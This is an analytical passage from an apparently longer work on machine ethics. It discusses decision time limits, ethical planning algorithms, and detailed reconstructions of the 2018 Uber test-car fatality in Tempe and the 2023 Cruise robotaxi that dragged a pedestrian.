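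A time-out prevents the endless wait by making the robot stop calculating after, say, a day and take a default action. The robot can still err, because releasing by default frees some engineers whose software is dangerous, and detaining by default holds some whose software is safe. Comparing the harm from each kind of error can settle which default is better.

For real machines, Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a proof of correctness that a computer can check. Checking a proof always finishes. As long as the proof covered the right safety property, a robot that rejected all software without a valid proof would never approve a dangerous program, though it would reject some safe ones. The robot could also reject the software without locking up its author.

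Turing's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real switch controller has finite memory, so in principle a checker could explore every state the controller can reach. In practice the checker would run out of time, because a memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies the halting problem to a military drone that has learned its moral commitments from data. After the drone decides to strike an airbase, civilians gather near the target. The drone starts to reconsider, and if it never reaches a new decision, the strike goes ahead. Passamonti argues that no separate checking machine could guarantee in advance that the drone will always reach a decision, and concludes that machines of this kind cannot be moral agents.

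The theorem only rules out a checker that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, so it does not support such a broad conclusion. Engineers can still write particular programs that are certain to stop, for instance by limiting how often each loop runs. This is also true of programs that learn from data. For example, a standard image-recognition network performs a fixed number of operations on each picture, even if its answers are hard to explain.

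The harm in Passamonti's example arises because the strike goes ahead by default. If the drone had to reconfirm the strike after any important change, a calculation that never finished would lead it to abort. That default has drawbacks too, since an enemy could protect a target by confusing the drone, and some situations have no safe default at all. Passamonti also says that a human operator would always reach a decision, but an operator who hesitates until the missile lands has also let the strike go ahead. With ten seconds left, a calculation that takes an hour is as useless as one that never ends, so the time limit is a much tighter constraint than undecidability.

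### Reasoning against the clock

In *The Chidi Anagonye Problem in Machine Ethics*, Kasenberg (2019) names this difficulty after a television character, an ethicist who thinks so long about every decision that he does little good. Kasenberg had built an algorithm that finds the behaviour that least violates a machine's norms when they conflict. It ran quickly with three or four norms but could take hours with seven or eight, because the time grows exponentially with the number of norms. If each extra norm multiplies the time by ten, a calculation that takes one second with four norms takes nearly three hours with eight.

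Kasenberg suggests borrowing human shortcuts, such as considering only promising options and stopping at an acceptable one. Deciding how long to think doesn't completely solve the problem, because that decision also takes time.

An anytime algorithm is one practical answer. It finds a usable solution quickly, keeps improving it, and can return the best one so far whenever it is interrupted. The aid software could start with the single most useful action, then try adding, removing and swapping actions, keeping any change that helps.

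The machine should stop calculating when further improvement would add less value than the delay would remove. Suppose a plan has a value of 100 × (1 − e^(−t)) after t minutes of calculation, and each minute of delay subtracts 10. The best time to stop is after 2.3 minutes, when the plan's value is 90 and the delay subtracts 23, which leaves 67. After seven minutes the plan's value is almost 100, but the delay subtracts 70, which leaves only 30.

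Anytime algorithms have two weaknesses in moral decisions. An early answer may break a rule that the machine has not yet checked, so the machine should rule out forbidden actions first. The best answer may also change during the calculation, and a machine that acts on each new answer may dither as the rescue robot did.

Another approach is to do the reasoning in advance and store the result as a policy, a table or rule that gives an action for each situation. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, tested a simple version in a simulation with ten situations. Each possible action had a fixed value between −40 and +40, which the programs learned by trying it. One program tried every action, then compared all the values each time the situation came up. A second also tried every action but stored the best one as a rule. Over 300 decisions, both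 settled on the best actions, but the second used a twentieth of the computing steps. A third took any action with a positive value, which was faster than comparing them all but gave worse results.

The saving in computation depended on the programs always recognising the situation, the values never changing, and bad actions doing no lasting harm when tried. Autonomous cars do not meet the last condition, because a car that learned by failing to brake for a child could kill the child.

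### Planners that treat ethics as a constraint

In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) also compute a policy in advance, but they separate the machine's task from its ethics. They model the task, such as driving to a destination quickly, as a Markov decision process, and the ethics as a constraint that the whole policy must satisfy, so speed can never compensate for breaking it. They call the resulting loss in performance the "price of morality". Their planner considers whole sequences of actions, unlike the rescue robot, which judged one action at a time. If no policy satisfies the constraint, the designers have to revise the task or the ethics.

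Svegliato and colleagues propose three constraints based on simplified ethical theories. The first, modelled on divine command theory, rules out any action that could lead to a forbidden state. The second sets a penalty for each neglected duty and limits the total expected penalty. The third, for virtue ethics, allows only actions that match examples of good behaviour. They also give an upper limit on the computing steps needed to check a policy against each constraint. The numbers below come from applying their formulas to a machine with five actions and either ten forbidden states, ten duties or ten examples of 20 steps each.

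| Constraint | Steps with 1,000 states | Steps with 2,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Examples of virtue | 3 million | 6 million |
| Duties | 150 million | 600 million |

Duties take the most computation to check because the check covers every pair of states, so doubling the number of states quadruples the work. All three checks are tractable in the number of states, but that number can be enormous. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the world, there are over a billion states, and the upper limit for checking duties is more than 10^20 steps. The method also assumes that the machine always knows which state it is in. Svegliato and colleagues suggest a partly observed model for tasks where it doesn't, but that brings back the much harder planning problem.

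*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) extends the method to theories that consider each affected person separately. These include utilitarianism, the Golden Rule and John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which an agent decides as if it did not know its own circumstances. In the paper's simulations, the theories differed in how much computation they needed and in whether any acceptable policy existed.

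The computation needed to build the constraint can grow exponentially with the number of people the machine considers. If a merging car allows for ten possible positions for each of six other drivers, it has to handle a million combinations. Leaving out three of the drivers reduces that to a thousand. Nashed and colleagues ask when such approximations are acceptable, given that ethical constraints are meant to stop developers from cutting corners. They note that a rule about staying in lane protects other motorists but may leave out cyclists, pedestrians and road workers. They argue that developers are less likely to forget people they have to list explicitly.

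## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

Uber's engineers had expected their test cars to meet pedestrians, but the software did not account for people crossing the road outside crosswalks. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

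The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software did what its designers had specified, so almost every step in the crash resulted from a design choice.

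### What the car detected

The car sensed its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software labelled each object a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its goal (what such an object usually does in that place) and its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it).

The software assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, which it treated as stationary, or to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still project a pedestrian's path from the person's measured speed as long as the label stayed "pedestrian", but it never gave Herzberg that label.

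| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
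| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its path |

Herzberg was in fact walking steadily from the car's left to its right. The lane widths suggest she covered about 9 metres in those 5.6 seconds.

Whenever the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label then stayed the same for a few tenths of a second, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, beside the car, as a vehicle or bicycle would.

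Discarding the pedestrian's old positions when her label changed made her predicted path depend on the label, which was the least reliable information the software had about her. The sensors kept locating her right up to the crash, but a person pushing a bicycle is easy to mislabel. Discarding old positions does make some sense if a new label might mean that the sensors have found a different object.

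At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer round it on the right. This plan would have worked for a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking to the right. Within 0.3 seconds she was fully in the car's path, and the car could no longer steer round her.

By then the sensors had recorded a series of the pedestrian's positions leading into the car's lane. In Parfit's terms, driving on was wrong relative to that evidence, but not relative to the software's description of the scene based on it.

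### The assumption about crosswalks

The software was limited by its assumption that people cross at crosswalks. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to use one, but the nearest crosswalks were 116 metres away in one direction and over 800 metres in the other, and a decorative brick area on the median looked like a path.

Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks, though the company had good reason to know that they did. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way. Uber had also used motorised dummies to train the operators for such crossings.

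Uber's operational design domain, the conditions in which the car was supposed to work, included driving at night and on roads where people crossed between crosswalks. Uber restricted testing in Tempe to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow.

Arizona law required Herzberg to give way to traffic. The NTSB concluded that her crossing was unsafe and that drugs may have impaired her judgement, since her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine. But Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road. A rule about who should give way doesn't reliably predict what people will do, and the driver's duty of care matters most when someone breaks that rule.

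The NTSB is not entirely consistent about how this assumption affected the car's sensing. In describing the crash data, it says the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. In its analysis, it treats labelling as a hard problem for any automated car and the missing goal as a separate weakness. If the lack of a crosswalk prevented the correct label, the assumption caused the sensing error directly. If not, it still made the error more serious, because even a correct label would not have told the software that she might be crossing.

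Either way, the car tracked her for 4.4 seconds before it predicted a collision.

### The last moment to brake

Uber limited the car's automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. It also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, the distance covered in that time is

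19.7 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6,

or about 25 metres. The car would then be travelling at 14.8 metres per second and, by the braking formula given earlier, would need another 16 metres to stop. The total is about 41 metres, which a car at 44 mph covers in 2.1 seconds. To stop before it reached Herzberg, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact.

At that moment, the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, which did not call for braking. It detected an emergency 0.9 seconds later, when the car was about 22 metres from her.

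Rough estimates show what braking from 43 mph could still have done at that point. The car hit her at 39 mph, having slowed a little for a planned right turn.

| Braking that starts 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Uber's limits at the time | Impact at about 35 mph |
| Same maximum braking, but with the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later | Impact at about 24 mph |
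| The most the Volvo's brakes could do on that road (9 m/s²), applied at once | Stops with about a metre to spare |

By the time the car recognised the emergency, it could no longer stop within the limits Uber had set. Most of the useful time had passed while the software was predicting the wrong path for the pedestrian.

### One second of suppressed braking

The car did not brake even then. If avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking than the limits allowed, the software held off braking for one second, a step that Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alert sounded when the second began.

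Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms might make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. Such manoeuvres can be dangerous in traffic. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many of those followed sudden braking.

Cooper and Levy (2022) argue in *Fast or Accurate?* that every autonomous vehicle involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy, since its sensors may disagree and reconciling their readings takes time. They want regulators to examine how each company makes this trade-off because it affects public safety.

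Uber's version had a logical flaw. After the one-second wait, the software braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. But the wait had begun because avoiding the collision already required more than those limits allowed, and a car that keeps going at nearly the same speed must brake even harder a second later. The software could therefore brake hard only if the hazard had moved or the first estimate had been wrong. If the hazard was real and stayed in the way, the software sounded an alert, began to slow the car gently and left the rest to the operator.

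The designers had also ruled out braking hard when it could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. That amounts to treating all collisions as equally bad, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive an impact at 24 mph than one at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that this choice made testing on public roads more dangerous.

In Tempe, the suppression ended and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg. The data do not show whether the gentle slowdown started before the operator took the wheel. In May, Fortune (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary finding that the system was "not designed to alert the operator". The final report shows that the system was designed to do so, but the alert came far too late to be useful.

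### The emergency brakes that Uber had switched off

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving. The two companies thought that Volvo's and Uber's radars would interfere with each other because they used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

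After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of the variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

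Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Its advantage was braking hard and without a one-second wait. It is an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, with a built-in reaction to a person on a collision course. In the simulation, that reaction did not depend on whether there was a crosswalk.

### The operator as backup

Uber relied on the operator instead. Its rules required operators to watch the road, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and note unusual events on a tablet. While the car was moving, the operator in this crash spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer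 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its data show no activity at the time. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) also reports claims that Uber had instructed her to monitor a work messaging channel continuously and that she believed an automatic braking system was on. Uber says she was supposed to check the channel only when not driving.

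An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg 74 metres ahead under working streetlights. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time. That figure seems cautious, since the stopping distance suggests the driver had about 2.6 seconds to brake fully.

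An operator who depended on a warning would have had much less chance of preventing the crash. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on how long drivers take to resume control after an automated car asks them to. One analysis of 520 cases from earlier research found an average of 2.72 seconds. The paper calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. Some drivers take far longer than the average, so a system designed around averages will not give them enough time.

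The operator needed to start braking about 1.1 seconds before the impact, at full force. If she took 1.14 seconds to respond, the alert had to sound at least 2.2 seconds before the impact, and if she took 2.72 seconds, at least 3.8 seconds before. Even an alert at the start of the suppression, 1.2 seconds before the impact, would have been too late.

A human backup therefore could not make up for the one-second delay. An attentive operator would have seen Herzberg and braked before the delay began, and one second was too short for an inattentive operator to react. The same applies to someone giving remote assistance, who would also have to learn of the hazard first.

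Even attentive operators could have difficulty judging when to intervene. Uber expected them to do so only if a collision was imminent, not because the software had mislabelled something. Since the car usually slowed down by itself, an operator who saw a pedestrian had a reason to wait for it to do so. The operator could not tell from watching the road that the software had got someone's path wrong, and each second of waiting left less time to avoid a collision. An operator who believed that automatic braking was on would have had even more reason to wait.

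People are also bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB cites research from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring showing that people's attention declines as automation becomes more reliable. Robert Sumwalt, then the agency's chairman, told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019) that drivers often stop paying attention while automation is in control, sometimes for long periods. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

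Uber had made the operator's job harder about five months before the crash, when it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using their phones by looking at video from inside the cars, and dismissed nine of them. Yet it seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that it had ever checked this operator's.

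Uber had designed its software to depend on a much more reliable operator than it had, and the decision threshold shows how much that mattered. In the earlier example, a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, and the threshold was about 0.001. If an operator catches 99 of every 100 hazards that the software misses, a software miss is on average only 10 times as bad as a needless stop, and the threshold rises to about 0.09. Software with that kind of backup can reasonably ignore many weak signals. But an operator who looks away 34 per cent of the time will miss about that share of hazards, even if she catches all the others. A software miss is then on average 340 times as bad as a needless stop, and the threshold should be about 0.003.

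### Probable cause and responsibility

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because of her phone, as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against their loss of attention, all of which the agency attributed to a poor safety culture
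- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The agency does not assign blame or legal liability, but its report names the operator as the probable cause. In *Death By Uber 4*, a human-factors analysis, Green finds this inexplicable because the report also recognises that a loss of vigilance is inevitable after so many uneventful trips.

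Green's objection is good, but it goes too far if it implies that the phone did not matter. A driver whose mind wanders may still notice a person in the road ahead, but one who is looking at the centre console will not. The probable cause fairly explains what went wrong that night, but it does little to help prevent the next crash, because other operators will also lose attention. The agency's six recommendations reflect this. They are addressed to regulators, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, or Uber, and ask for reviews of companies' safety plans before testing and for a complete safety management system at Uber.

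Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family without admitting liability (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*). The operator, however, was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, 2023, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*).

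*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* questions whether Uber had supported the safety driver well enough for her to bear moral responsibility for the crash. On Bradley's account of inability and blame, she and Uber could both be responsible. One second before the impact, she could no longer prevent it because she had been looking down, and the car could not stop in time because of the speed, braking limits and slow prediction method Uber had chosen.

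### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it had changed the software in several ways:

- The software could now predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- It kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed.
- It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even if that would only reduce the severity of a collision.
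- The jerk limit was four times as high.

After the crash, Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority, so Volvo's warning and emergency braking now stayed on. Uber also went back to two operators per car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. In Tempe, a chime set to sound after three seconds would have gone off three seconds before the impact, early enough for a driver with the average response time measured in real cars to respond.

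Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, with nearly twice the distance it needed to stop, even under the old braking limits.

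The company ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied, and the new version included other changes. Still, the estimates for braking at 1.2 seconds suggest that better prediction accounted for most of the improvement. With the old predictions, the car would still have hit her at about 24 mph, even with the new jerk limit and no suppression.

Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the suppression. That is encouraging, but it applies only to driving at up to 25 mph, where a car has more time to react and needs hard braking less often. The original worry could still be justified at 45 mph.

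Uber later sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another driverless-vehicle developer. The NTSB closed its recommendation to the unit in 2024. BTW Media (2026) reports that US oversight of driverless-vehicle testing still had important gaps in July 2026.

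## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco braked too late to avoid a pedestrian and stopped with her underneath. It should have waited there, but it drove on and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software had waited a second when it should have braked.

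The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. Staff in Arizona gave remote assistance, but only when a car requested it. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed the findings with a California regulator, with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) used Exponent's findings to reconstruct the events and judged the car more harshly than Exponent had.

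### The first collision

The taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the taxi in the right-hand lane. Both set off when the light turned green. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking first, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her in front of the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

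| Seconds before (−) or after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk; taxi at 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane; taxi at 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; taxi at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead; taxi at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering; taxi at 19.1 mph |
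| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again |
| 5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and starts to stop the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi's software tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian accurately until they collided. Almost two seconds before the collision, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with one hitting the other. But the software checked only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's own, not whether two other road users might hit each other, so it predicted that neither would enter the taxi's lane. As the pedestrian tumbled over the Nissan, the software lost her and then detected her only intermittently. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software had discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions because it changed the label it gave her.

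Koopman also criticises the taxi's earlier driving. It more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent in its lane, because the software predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman thinks the taxi may have broken a California rule on slowing down for people in crosswalks.

A rule like that protects people when something unexpected happens. If the taxi had stayed at 13.5 mph after the pedestrian left its lane, it would have been roughly 13 metres away when she landed in front of it, based on a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. It could then have stopped in time even with a latency of 1.7 seconds.

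### Half a second too late

According to Exponent, the taxi would have avoided the pedestrian if the software had commanded braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. The command came about half a second after she landed, and the taxi slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her.

This finding is less damning than it sounds, because no machine can detect an obstacle instantly. At 18.4 mph and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 4.8 metres. The car would cover the remaining 1.7 metres in 0.2 seconds, which is enough time for the brakes to respond but leaves none for the software to detect anyone. A somewhat faster response would still have helped, because each tenth of a second of full braking slows the car by about 1.6 mph.

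In a shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman connects the half-second to the trade-off between reacting quickly and braking for hazards that aren't there. He credits Cruise for programming the software to assume that an unidentified object might be a person. Because of that assumption, the software braked hard even though it was not reliably identifying the object ahead as a pedestrian.

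The taxi had a much better chance to avoid her when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi was then about 23 metres from where it later hit her. At 17.6 mph it needed about 10 metres to stop, including the half-second its software took to react and 0.2 seconds for the brakes. Exponent says the taxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, but this is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures.

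Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing. Exponent puts drivers' usual response time to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds. A driver in the taxi's place would have had to brake within about 2.1 seconds of the first collision to stop in time, so most drivers would probably have hit her too. But a machine that can respond in half a second should do better.

### A frontal collision mistaken for a side impact

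After a collision, the software chose a fallback action based on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved, and how severe the impact was. It got the pedestrian's location wrong. Its failure to identify her made no difference, because at this stage it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person.

The software located an impact using the positions it had tracked just beforehand. The pedestrian was in a blind spot close to the taxi's body, where the lidar sensors detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software concluded that she was beside the taxi and that the collision was a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

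The software classified the collision as a side impact, which it rated as less severe than a frontal one, and responded by pulling over to the outermost lane. After a frontal collision, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software's map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software treated the spot as unsuitable and drove on to find another. The move would have been unnecessary even if the pedestrian had been standing unhurt beside the taxi.

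### Why driverless cars pull over

When an automated vehicle cannot continue normally, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the standard that defines this condition does not require the risk to be as low as possible.

Cruise chose among several fallback actions that can lead to this state, depending on how well the car could still drive. A car with a harmless fault finished its shift, and one with a more serious fault pulled over. A car stopped quickly in its lane if it could no longer drive itself normally.

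Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, where the car can be hit from behind and blocks other traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that stopped in bad places. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, a driverless car in Austin obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting.

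San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis before the Cruise crash. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over immediately because of these complaints. The company's investigation gives no reason for pulling over except the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition.

Pulling over is safe only if the space the car moves through is empty, including the space underneath it. That is usually a reasonable assumption for a car with a faulty sensor, but not for one that has just hit a person. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. The Cruise taxi did analyse its surroundings, but it had no reliable information about the space underneath it.

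*Automated vehicles* (2026) says there should be a strong incentive to get a car that has stopped in a lane to the shoulder or back into traffic, but warns that moving again may confuse drivers who expect the car to stay put.

### Moving again after 0.05 seconds

The taxi stopped, and a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over. Every tenth of a second had mattered before the impact, but once the taxi was stationary on a street with a 25 mph limit, waiting a minute would have caused little harm.

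If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the taxi should again stay put when the probability that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.001. The taxi had just hit something that its own rules treated as a person, and it had no reliable evidence of where that person had gone, so the probability was far above that threshold.

The threshold would be higher on a motorway, where traffic could hit the stationary car, or if the car had caught fire. A rule to stay put after hitting a person therefore needs exceptions, and the car has to recognise when one applies, although none did in this case.

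The taxi requested remote assistance but set off without waiting for an answer. According to Koopman's timeline, staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already dragging the pedestrian. One of them later described seeing her thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Luu transcribed internal messages from the company's investigation, in which a senior manager wrote that the taxi had moved before staff connected. On either account, staff had no chance to stop it from setting off.

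If the car had waited a few more seconds, staff would have had a chance to see what had happened. They might still have misjudged the crash, since Cruise at first classified it as minor, for reasons Koopman considers unexplained. But if a car must stay still until someone lets it move, slow or confused staff will usually only keep a lane blocked for longer. Koopman recommends that no car move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who may be underneath.

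### Evidence the software did not use

A human driver cannot see under a car either. But Exponent concludes that an alert driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating. The taxi's sensors had recorded several signs that someone was underneath:

- A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected her legs briefly but did not identify or track them.
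- The anti-lock brakes activated 0.23 seconds after the impact, when the left front wheel ran over her.
- At 3.8 seconds, a wheel spun because her body was resisting the taxi's movement.
- By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel had turned by a noticeably different amount from the others.

The taxi stopped because its software misread the last sign. According to Luu's notes, the software attributed the difference between the wheels to a faulty speed sensor. Its fallback for that fault was to slow down gradually, which took another three seconds. Without this second wrong diagnosis, the taxi could have continued up to 100 feet (30 metres) in search of a place to stop.

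Some of these signs can have innocent causes, since a bump can come from a pothole and a wheel can spin on a wet road. They were strong evidence of a trapped person only because the taxi had just hit someone, and the software did not make that connection. The camera image was clearer, but according to Koopman, Cruise had apparently not trained the software on pictures of legs sticking out from under a car.

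Koopman says that the taxi in effect forgot the pedestrian, and suggests that software should keep allowing for people it has lost track of. Exponent says that the trouble identifying her did not contribute to the pull-over, because the software would have treated any object of that kind as a person. Both can be right, because the software registered that the taxi had probably hit a person but kept no record that someone was still unaccounted for. Such a record would have been a reason to stay still even if the software could not locate her.

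The taxi broke a moral rule that everyone accepted, because its software did not detect that the rule applied. When Cruise met federal regulators the next morning, someone said that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Luu reports that people disagree about who said it, but in every version the other side agreed.

### Cruise's explanation and Koopman's objections

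In January 2024, Cruise said that a hit-and-run driver had thrown the pedestrian into the path of its car, which "unavoidably struck her". It said the car then pulled over mainly because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and partly because of the map error. Cruise's chief executive at the time of the crash had called it an extremely rare "edge case". The day after the crash, regulators' questions about whether the taxi should have anticipated it were called "insane hypotheticals" by a Cruise employee, and a company lawyer agreed.

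Koopman accepts that the Nissan driver behaved badly. But that driver did not cause the dragging, and Koopman argues that other people's mistakes are a normal part of traffic that a driverless car has to handle. He considers it foreseeable that a car will hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. Engineers may not be able to predict where the person will land, but they can program the car to slow down when a collision next to it looks likely.

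Koopman also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent treats the software as capable enough to accelerate towards a pedestrian because it predicts she will be gone, yet does not fault it for failing to anticipate a collision that its own predictions indicated. Exponent also judges the taxi's braking against an ordinary human driver, although a computer can react faster than any human. This objection is fair for the period before the impact. For the pull-over, Exponent does hold the taxi to the standard of an attentive driver and finds that it fell short.

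The fault's rarity is also a limited defence, because a fleet drives so many miles. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would cover 38 million miles a year. At the estimated rates, that would mean on average between about four such collisions a year and one every two or three years. Koopman notes that road deaths are commonly counted per 100 million miles, so events this rare largely determine how safe a car is.

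### The recall

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. It updated the part that detects collisions and chooses the response, and said a car with the new version would have stayed still after this crash. The recall report does not explain how the update works, or how much more often cars would stop and block a lane.

The update dealt only with what a car does after a collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. The car had tried to avoid the person in all five. The agency closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating, without requiring any change to how the cars drove before a collision.

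California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had not told regulators plainly that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

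## A driving algorithm that divides risk among road users

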